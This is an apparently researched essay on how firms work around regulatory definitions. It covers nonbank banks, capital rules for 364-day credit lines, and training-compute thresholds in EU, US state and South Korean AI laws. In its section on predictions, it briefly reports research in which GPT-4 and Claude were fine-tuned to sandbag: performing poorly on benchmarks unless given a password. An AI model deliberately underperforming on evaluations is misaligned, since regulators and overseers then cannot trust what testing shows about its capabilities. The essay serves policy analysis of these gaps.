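In 1984 the Federal Reserve tried to settle the matter with a regulation. It redefined demand deposits to include any that a bank repaid on demand "as a matter of practice", and it widened the definition of commercial loans to include purchases of short-term company debt. Dimension Financial, one of the companies that challenged the rule, planned 31 nonbank banks in 25 states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Ruling Gives Major Boost to ‘Non-Bank’ Banking*.

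In *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Federal Reserve's broader definition of a bank without dissent. The justices accepted that NOW accounts generally serve the same purpose as checking accounts, and that there was "much to be said" for regulating institutions equivalent to banks. But Congress had listed particular transactions instead of defining banks by equivalence. The Act covered deposits that customers had a legal right to withdraw on demand, and the usual practice of paying NOW account withdrawals on demand did not create that right. The Federal Reserve could use its power to prevent evasions within the Act's boundaries, but not to change them.

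In the U.S. Trust case, the Eleventh Circuit had ruled in 1985 that the Florida plan violated the Act's policy even though it complied with the definition. The court reversed itself after *Dimension* because the Supreme Court's decision "squarely rejects" that reasoning.

### The 1987 statute and its exemptions

Congress responded with the *Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987*, which opens by stating its purpose as "To regulate nonbank banks". The new definition covers any institution with federal deposit insurance and keeps the two-activity test as an alternative. Dropping commercial loans is no longer enough to avoid the definition. A bank would have to give up insured deposits, which for most banks would mean closing the business. Companies that already owned nonbank banks could keep them, subject to limits on new activities and growth.

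The statute also exempted several kinds of institution, including savings and loan associations, credit card banks, certain trust companies and industrial loan companies, which are lenders chartered by a few states. An industrial loan company generally qualifies if it takes no demand deposits or has less than $100 million in assets. The exemption therefore keeps part of the old test, and a company that qualifies can still offer NOW accounts.

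In 2012, GAO's *Bank Holding Company Act* counted 1,002 exempt institutions with about 7 percent of the banking system's assets. All but 57 were savings and loan associations, whose parent companies the Federal Reserve supervised under another law. Those 57 held less than 1 percent of assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Industrial Loan Companies (ILCs)* counted 23 such companies in March 2020, whose parents could still own industrial or commercial businesses. Financial technology companies had begun applying for new ones. The new definition seems to have kept the gap small, but the remaining exemption attracts the kind of owner the original Act was meant to keep out of banking.

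### The 364-day credit line

Nobody needed to go to court over another banking threshold, because regulators had written it as a plain number. A credit line is a bank's promise to lend up to a set amount whenever the customer asks. Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. Under the international rules that the Basel Committee of bank supervisors agreed in 1988, the capital for the unused part of a line was

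capital = unused amount × conversion factor × risk weight × 8%

The conversion factor turns a promise to lend into an equivalent amount of actual lending. It was 50 percent for a commitment of more than one year and zero for a commitment of up to one year. The risk weight for an ordinary company was 100 percent. For an unused line of $100 million,

two-year line: $100 million × 50% × 100% × 8% = $4 million

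364-day line: $100 million × 0% × 100% × 8% = $0

If capital costs a bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the longer line costs it an extra $400,000 a year. A bank that offered a 364-day line instead could share the saving with its customer by charging a lower fee, and the 364-day line became a standard product that many companies renewed every year.

The regulators had a sensible reason to treat short commitments as safer, since a bank can refuse to renew the credit line of a customer in trouble. A company that switched from a five-year line to a 364-day one gave its bank that protection. But a 364-day line is hardly any safer than a 370-day one. Convenience might explain a length of about a year, but stopping one day short suggests that the rule determined the exact length, as with the 17.9-inch arrows.

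Before the financial crisis, banks also provided such lines to investment vehicles that held mortgages and other loans and borrowed short-term from investors. In 2004, American regulators introduced a small capital requirement for lines to these vehicles, with a conversion factor of 10 percent. When many investors stopped lending to the vehicles in August 2007, the vehicles turned to their banks, which had set aside little capital for the risk.

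The Basel Committee has since revised the general rule twice. The table shows the capital required for the same $100 million line under each version, using the standard method and the same risk weight.

| Basel rules | 364-day line | Two-year line |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $0 | $4 million |
| 2004 | $1.6 million | $4 million |
| 2017 | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |

The 2004 version shrank the notch by raising the factor for short commitments to 20 percent, a change American regulators adopted in 2013. The 2017 version removed the notch by setting the factor at 40 percent for both short and long commitments, though countries have introduced that version at different times.

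It left a notch elsewhere, because a line that the bank can cancel at any time without notice has a factor of only 10 percent and so needs $0.8 million of capital. A bank could add a cancellation clause that it does not expect to use, much as the Trust Company of New Jersey added its notice clause. The Basel Committee seems to have anticipated this, because it asks national supervisors to consider whether anything prevents banks from cancelling in practice.

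### Form and substance

Much of the difference between the court decisions comes from the wording of the laws. Ford's purpose mattered because "principally designed" refers to a purpose, whereas "legal right" refers to a form, which a depositor either has or does not. A single word mattered in an earlier case that the Federal Circuit discussed, about a tariff category for bicycles "not designed for use with" wide tyres. The importer had shipped its bicycles with narrow tyres and wanted the court to consider its intent. That court refused, because the word "not" limited the category to bicycles that could not take wide tyres.

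Wilshire lost and Foothill's owner won, although both cases depended on the same phrase. The difference was that Foothill's notice clause did more than change the legal category. It came from state law and belonged to a type of account that also paid interest and was not open to every customer. Wilshire's clause only changed the category, just as Ford's rear seat only changed the duty.

The Third Circuit's reasoning probably did not survive *Dimension*, because it rested partly on a power that the Supreme Court then read narrowly. The Federal Reserve had also argued against Wilshire that depositors who relied on the trust company's letter might be able to hold it to its statement that it would not require notice, and would then still have a legal right to their money on demand. That argument fits the text better, but the Third Circuit found it unnecessary to decide the point.

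The scope of the government's request probably mattered too. Customs wanted a ruling on one van design, and a court can treat one arrangement as a sham without changing the rule for anyone else. The Federal Reserve wanted to redefine banking for the whole industry, which looked much more like writing a new law.

### Which products end up in court

Category disputes arise only when officials notice a product and think it worth challenging. Customs opened its investigation of Ford in 2012, about three years after the first vans arrived. If Ford had fitted better seats and left them in, there would probably have been no case and no public record of its reasons for the design. Court files therefore overrepresent crude changes, such as disposable seats and empty notice clauses, relative to thorough redesigns.

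They also contain too many close cases, because the two sides tend to settle when the outcome is obvious, so the share of cases that companies win is a poor measure of how often they succeed in changing category. The number of cases is also a poor measure of how common the practice is, because one case can affect many products or other lawsuits. The Ford appeal concerned a single shipment to Baltimore but affected a whole line of vans, and four other lawsuits were waiting on the outcome of *Toy Biz*.

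GAO's figures for nonbank banks avoid some of this bias because they cover every application for a new national charter, not just the disputed ones. But they leave out institutions with state charters. They also count applications, which did not necessarily lead to open banks, because a federal court in Florida blocked new national charters for nonbank banks in February 1985.

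## The law's text: how AI statutes define general-purpose and frontier models

The customs and banking cases depended largely on whether a definition described a purpose or a form, and AI statutes contain both sorts of wording. The EU defines a general-purpose model by what it can competently do, which officials have to judge, while California defines a frontier model mostly by how many arithmetic operations were used to train it. A number leaves less to argue about than a purpose does, but companies and regulators can still disagree about which operations to count and who performed them.

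### The EU's two categories

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many other systems. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, applies however the developer puts the model on the market, whether by selling access over the internet or by publishing the weights. It excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

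That definition contains no number. The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on these models, supplied one in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the "indicative criterion" as covering a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is about the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the formula compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens, such a model reaches 10^23 FLOP at roughly 16.7 trillion tokens.

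The Commission's experts looked at eight reference models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so at least one model was below the threshold.

Under the guidelines, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it is well above the 10^23 criterion, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it falls below it. A developer can therefore stay out of the category by keeping a model narrow, which seems to be what legislators intended.

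Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company that relies on the 10^23 threshold knows how the Commission reads the Act, but a court could read it differently, as the US Supreme Court did when it rejected the Federal Reserve's definition of a bank.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model falls into the stricter category, models with systemic risk, if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act itself presumes high-impact capabilities when the cumulative compute used for training "is greater than 10^25" FLOP. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to this article from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act.

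Article 52 requires the provider, the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market, to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers budget compute before a large run, so they will usually know before training ends. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that providers can contest the presumption.

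A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the presumption, but the Commission can still designate its model. The criteria in Annex XIII to the Act include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. A model is presumed to have a large effect on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives "reach, scalability, or scaffolding" as ways in which a model below the threshold could pose systemic risk. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in stages. The designation power reduces the expected benefit of stopping just short of the threshold, by an amount that depends on how often the Commission uses it.

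Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The largest fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3 percent of global turnover, whichever is higher. The figures of €35 million and 7 percent that Yew and colleagues cite apply to practices the Act bans. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The following month, Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) said the Commission's AI Office had reportedly started to use its enforcement powers.

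### What the EU counts

Under Recital 111 of the Act's preamble, the "cumulative" total includes the computation for any work meant to make a model more capable before its release. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. Synthetic data is material that one model produces for another to learn from.

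The recital lists the compute used to generate synthetic data but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses another 1 × 10^24 to generate training data with it, and trains a smaller model on that data with 5 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 6 × 10^24, below the threshold, if the large model's training doesn't count, and 5.6 × 10^25 if it does. The recital's list begins with "such as", so the Commission could argue for the larger figure, but the literal wording favors the developer. DLA Piper notes that smaller variants of a qualifying larger model still count as general-purpose, which keeps the smaller model under the ordinary duties but doesn't settle whether it poses systemic risk.

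The guidelines are firmer about successive versions. They treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run and including everything the provider does to the model afterwards. A developer can reset the count by starting a new pre-training run, but not by renaming an update or hiring a contractor to do the later training, because work done on the provider's behalf counts too.

Providers may estimate the total by any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. Some tolerance is unavoidable, since few developers log every operation, but this margin is much larger than the change a developer near the threshold would need to cross it. A provider could in good faith record 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25.

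### Three American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

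The word "integer" closes a small gap, because chips can do some training arithmetic with whole numbers, and a law that counted only floating-point operations would exclude it. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point operations.

The California count must include the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the training rewards its successes.) This wording stops a developer from staying under the threshold by splitting the work into a base model at 9 × 10^25 operations and an "updated" one at another 9 × 10^25. The list does not mention synthetic data, but the count "shall include" the listed items and is not expressly limited to them, so the state could argue that generating the data was part of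 the training.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first defined frontier models differently. A model had to pass 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The New York State Senate's earlier *Responsible AI safety and education act* also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, if the distilled model cost more than $5 million in compute to make. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law applies from 1 January 2027.

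The amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation clause. A developer can no longer escape the category by getting its compute cheaply, but a small model trained on a frontier model's outputs is now outside it unless that model passes 10^26 operations by itself. The remaining definition, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches California's almost word for word.

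Illinois also copied the definition in SB 315. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor begin a year later. A shared definition makes compliance simpler, but it also leaves a developer just below 10^26 outside all three laws. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* warns that pending federal bills could pre-empt state requirements.

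### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply only to systems that meet three conditions: cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, use of state-of-the-art technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. A developer can avoid the duties by failing whichever condition is easiest to fail, as with the old two-activity test for banks. A company with a very large but unremarkable model could argue that it isn't state of the art, which would get easier every few months as competitors released better models.

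The ministry in charge has drafted a notice on how to carry out these duties. Business Software Alliance's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), a comment from a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, quotes the draft's rule for counting computation. The count covers all training-related computation, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but a company may leave out computation that did not materially contribute to better performance. This exception would give a company near the threshold an incentive to claim that some of its computation made no material contribution, and the alliance complains that the draft does not explain what a material contribution is.

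The fines are small. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, puts the maximum at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and says the ministry has promised not to impose fines for the first year. The ministry can still order a company to correct a violation.

| Law | Threshold | Computing named in the rule | Company-size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | More than 10^23 FLOP plus type of output (indicative) | Pre-training, synthetic data, fine-tuning | None |
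| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Pre-training, synthetic data, fine-tuning | None |
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Over $500 million revenue for the heavier duties |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus two other conditions | All training-related computing, including data preparation (draft) | None for the safety duties |

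### Counting one model

A developer might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a language model, 2 × 10^24 in later training and 1 × 10^24 to generate training data. The model would be general-purpose in the EU however the compute is counted, because pre-training alone is 80 times the indicative figure. It would not be a frontier model in the American states or be covered by the Korean safety duties, because the full total is only 11 percent of 10^26.

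The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. In this case, pre-training and later training total exactly 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold. But Recital 111 also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

A model ten times larger is well over the EU's line by any method but raises the same problem at 10^26.

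| What is counted | Total for the model | EU systemic-risk presumption | Ten times larger: American states | Ten times larger: South Korea's compute condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| Pre-training and later training | 1 × 10^25 | No, exactly at the line | No, exactly at the line | Yes |
| Pre-training, later training and data generation | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

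The American state laws cover the larger model only if the "computing power" used to train it includes the power used to make its training data, which is unclear from the statutes. The model meets South Korea's condition even without counting that power. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* gives the wording as "not less than" 10^26, so a model trained with exactly that amount qualifies. But the developer could bring the total below the threshold by showing that as little as 1 percent of the later training did not improve the model.

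The developer of the smaller model could change the EU result by cutting slightly more than 9 percent of the total compute or by changing where the data comes from. If it downloads a dataset that someone else generated and published, it has a good argument for leaving out the compute used to generate that data, even though the finished model may be identical. It could also adjust its estimate, since the permitted margin of error is three times the amount by which the model exceeds the threshold. Describing the later training as a separate update would not help, because the guidelines add the update to the same model's total.

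### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies start from a model that another company trained. A law that gave all of them a provider's full duties would put a small firm adapting a published model to answer tax questions under the same rules as the firm that built it. But if the law exempted them all, a company could avoid those duties by starting from someone else's weights, however much training it added.

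Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

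Suppose a company modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The original is over the EU's systemic-risk threshold and under everyone else's.

| Compute added | EU, original compute known | EU, original compute unknown | American states | South Korea's compute condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | Not a provider | Not a provider | Not a frontier model | No |
| 5 × 10^24 | Not a provider | Provider | Not a frontier model | No |
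| 1.2 × 10^25 | Provider | Provider | Not a frontier model | No |
| 8 × 10^25 | Provider | Provider | Frontier model, but the company may not be a frontier developer | Yes |

In the second row, the legal result depends on what the company knows. The fallback prevents a company from avoiding the duties by not asking how large the original model was. It also gives the original developer some influence over its customers' duties, because publishing its compute figure lets them do three times as much modification before those duties apply.

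The allowance grows with the original model's training compute. A company may add up to 10^25 FLOP to this model without becoming a provider. That amount equals the systemic-risk threshold for a model built from scratch. If the original had taken 3 × 10^26, the allowance would be 10^26. If one company adds 9 × 10^24 to this model and passes the result to an unrelated firm that adds another 9 × 10^24, neither has added more than a third of the original compute, though together they have added 60 percent. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could treat the two additions as a single modification, especially if the firms had planned this.

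California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and has personally "used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification. The company in the last row has made a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. But it used only 8 × 10^25 itself. On the most natural reading, neither it nor the original developer is a frontier developer, so nobody owes any duties for the finished model. The state could answer that the specification itself includes the original run. That answer is stronger in Illinois, which left out the words about what the person has used.

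SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*. SB 53 has no such test, so a company that fine-tunes a published frontier model has no obligations under it unless the company's own computing reaches the full threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets New York's law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

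South Korea's draft notice would instead put all the duties on the company whose modification brings a system into the category. The Business Software Alliance objects that this company knows least about how the original developer trained the model, while the original developer has no duties because it stayed below 10^26. The alliance represents firms that would bear the cost, but its objection is fair. It asks that a modifier be responsible only for risks from its own changes. The EU's Recital 109 already limits a modifier's ordinary duties in this way, for example by letting it add information about the new training data to the existing documentation.

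These tests all measure a modification by its size, except for part of the Korean one. A company can remove a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning, far below any one-third threshold, and the result may be more dangerous than a large modification that teaches the model Finnish. The Korean criteria, as Eichen summarises them, also include whether fine-tuning changes a system's scope or risk profile, and whether the modifier has changed its architecture or the setting in which people use it. Another example in the guidelines is "retaining" at least a third of the parameters, which presumably means retraining them, because nearly every modified model retains most of what it started with.

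### Release and internal use

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes research and prototyping before that point. A developer can therefore train a model of any size without having duties under the Act while the model remains in the laboratory, and can release it elsewhere first.

Under Recital 97, the exclusion covers purely internal uses of a model only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used an unreleased model to write research code for its next one might qualify, but a bank that used its own model to decide on loans would not. Under the same recital, a company that builds its own model into a product it sells in the EU has placed the model on the market, even if customers never use the model directly.

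The American laws apply earlier. In all three states, a company can become a frontier developer when it starts training a model. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that covers the risks of using its models internally, and must send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state, while New York and Illinois require the regulator to agree to it.

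A developer that keeps a model in-house still avoids one duty, publishing a transparency report. It must publish one only when it "deploys" a new or substantially modified frontier model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party. The definition covers use, modification and copying, so publishing the weights and selling access both count. It excludes giving a third party the model for the "primary" purpose of developing or evaluating it, and Illinois also exempts research. This exception lets outside testers examine a model before launch without triggering the report. A company could try to use it for a wide release by calling the release a "research preview", but a regulator could argue that a preview with a million users has a different primary purpose.

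The statutes are less specific about which modifications are substantial. California requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides this. The developer therefore writes the test for when it must produce a new report, and the definition doesn't stop it from releasing a long series of updates that each fall short of that test. Having to publish the test and follow it restrains the developer somewhat.

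A developer could also avoid New York's law by staying out of the state. The law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so the developer would need to keep its staff, users and data centre elsewhere. Few developers would give up that market to avoid a set of reports.

### Open-source models and universities

The EU exempts providers of openly published models from some documentation requirements. Under Article 53, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, these providers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the architecture and usage. The provider still needs a copyright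 policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

Changing a licence takes little effort, so repackaging looks easiest in this part of the Act. The Commission's guidelines block the most obvious routes. They deny the exemption to models whose licences forbid commercial use or distribution, or require large users to get separate permission, and to providers that charge for access. Yew and colleagues' example of open-washing, a developer that releases a model but withholds useful documentation, is harder to stop because the Act requires information on usage without specifying how good it must be.

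The exemption ends when a model poses a systemic risk. A provider whose open model goes from 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP gains the new duties and also loses the exemption from old ones, so the notch at 10^25 is larger for open models than for closed ones. Open-source developers therefore have somewhat more reason than closed-source developers to plan their training around that threshold.

None of the three American definitions contains an open-source exemption. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a public research consortium. The exemption does not cover a company that later sells a university's model, but a company that acquired the finished model would not have trained it, and so would probably not be a frontier developer either. For now, the wording matters less than the expense, because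 almost no university can afford to train a model using 10^26 operations.

### Revenue and corporate structure

The American state laws place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a framework, report on internal use or, in Illinois, pay for an audit. Civil penalties in New York and California also apply only to large developers, and New York's are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but these statutes set no civil penalty if they don't.

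The affiliate rule stops a company from avoiding the revenue threshold by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, even through intermediaries. The banking law that counted a whole group's assets worked similarly. The rule does not cover investors without control, so a laboratory with $100 million in revenue still counts as small even if a technology company with $200 billion in revenue owns 30 percent of it and supplies all its chips without controlling it.

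A developer's revenue can also lag behind the ability of its models. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train one of the world's most capable models and have almost no sales. And because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer whose revenue rises from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 does not count as large until 2028.

Whether this is a loophole depends on the law's purpose, which California's legislature stated in SB 53. The findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and add that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law. A company that stays small is doing what the legislature expected, but one that is small on paper while working at the frontier fits the findings much less well.

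The affiliate rule covers revenue but not compute. Suppose one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and a sister company finishes it with 5 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model at 1.2 × 10^26, but under the California wording neither company has used more than 10^26 itself. The split works like taking deposits in one subsidiary and making loans in another. New York and Illinois guard against it by defining a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", which fits two sister companies well. California's definitions include no equivalent. A court there might find that the parent had "initiated the training" and used both companies' computers to do it, but it would have to read that into the text.

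### Who can change the numbers

The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware mean the number no longer reflects the state of the art. A developer that plans a model at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP risks the threshold dropping before the model is ready.

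That risk is smaller in California. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed this power and had the Department of Technology recommend changes instead. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them. New York and Illinois also ask their agencies to recommend updates, with first reports due in 2028 and 2029.

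The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, and whether a developer can tell before it begins training. Outside verification would make it riskier for a developer to misstate how much training it did. Knowing this early helps a developer comply, but it is equally useful to one that wants to know exactly how much training it can do without being covered.

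## Predictions and experiments: how AI models could be moved across a legal line

A threshold on training operations determines which models a law covers, but not how capable a model below the threshold can be. To study that question, some researchers read the statutes as a firm trying to avoid coverage would, while others estimate how much capability a developer can gain from computing that the law does not count.

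### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sort avoision under the EU's AI Act by how much of the law the firm hopes to escape. A firm that targets the Act's scope hopes to escape all of it, as with the human veneer or the video labels produced outside the EU. A firm that targets an exemption accepts that the Act applies but claims one of its exceptions. A firm that targets a category accepts most of the law but tries to qualify for a class with fewer obligations, such as general-purpose models without systemic risk.

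The Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Yew and colleagues expect some firms to describe commercial work as research. They cite Japan as a precedent, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules. In AI companies, the same team often does research and builds products, so a dataset made under the exemption could end up in a commercial model without anyone deciding to break a rule. The exemption is less useful for a finished model, because once the developer sells the model, it is no longer used solely for research.

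At the level of categories, a firm could try to influence the evidence about a model's capabilities. It might report only benchmarks on which the model does badly, or train the model to do badly when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. In an experiment that Yew and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude so that a password changed how well they performed on a benchmark. Sandbagging is therefore feasible, but it fits poorly under avoision because the nearest precedent Yew and colleagues offer, Volkswagen's defeat devices, was illegal, and the AI Act provides for fines for giving the Commission misleading information.

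A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A company can try to avoid those duties by steering the system with written instructions instead of fine-tuning it. It can then argue that it has modified nothing, even when the effect is much the same.

These are predictions, and Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision to test them against. There is more technical evidence about the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated how much training compute a developer could save with each of four techniques. They wrote in January 2025, when a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but their estimates apply equally to the EU's threshold and the newer state laws.

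### Further training

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training run, and people do it constantly. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore did not want a law to count all of it. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably makes a model better in general, as measured by its loss, the average error in predicting the next token. In the scaling law they used, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Since loss varies by about 1 percent by chance, they required a fall of 2 percent:

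extra compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 = 14.4 percent

They rounded this up to 15 percent and proposed that fine-tuning should count towards the threshold only above that share of the original compute.

The figure marks the smallest general improvement that a statistician could detect, not the point at which a model becomes more dangerous. The proposal would also create its own notch. A developer with a model at 9 × 10^25 operations could add 1.3 × 10^25 more and still report 9 × 10^25, even though the true total exceeds 10^26. The EU and the American states avoid this by counting all of a developer's own fine-tuning.

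Reinforcement learning has since produced large gains from modest amounts of further training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on a hard mathematics test. Epoch AI guesses that the additional training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original compute. OpenAI has not published the figure or confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and part of the gain comes from o1 working longer on each problem. The evidence is clearer for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as the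 original training run.

According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), an ordinary model of similar scale would need about ten times the training compute to match reasoning models on certain tests. A legal compute count can therefore be accurate and still be a poor measure of a model's capability, because an operation spent on reasoning counts the same as any other. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that California's vetoed SB 1047, which was meant for the next generation of frontier models, would probably not have covered the early o1 models.

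A law could in principle give more weight to operations that add more capability, but Epoch AI doubts that anyone understands the relationship between operations and capability well enough to set the weights. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research service, focuses instead on counting every operation. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at a task can take far more computing than the learning that follows. The study's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each practice move and 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99 percent of the operations.

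They would still let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was a fifth the size of the original run, or about 17 percent of the total, so it would have fitted within that allowance.

### Learning from a larger model

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that techniques that reuse an existing model, mainly distillation, can reduce compute by up to a factor of ten. They based this figure on results that measure different things. TinyBERT, an early distilled language model, was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. Orca, trained on the output of OpenAI's models, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. A game-playing program that learned from older programs needed 9.6 times fewer training steps than one trained from scratch.

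A student model ten times smaller than its teacher may not perform as well, so tenfold is better read as an upper limit on the reduction in compute. In the like-for-like comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos include, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

A student model costs little to train because someone has already paid to train its teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported direct development costs of under $6 million left out the cost of training R1, the stronger model from which V3 had partly learned. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including the training of teachers and work by formal partners. They would exempt models that anyone can download for free, since the compute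 used to train them is often impossible to trace. But they would still count a developer's own recent open releases, perhaps those from the previous six months, so that a company couldn't publish a half-trained model, download it again and restart the count at zero.

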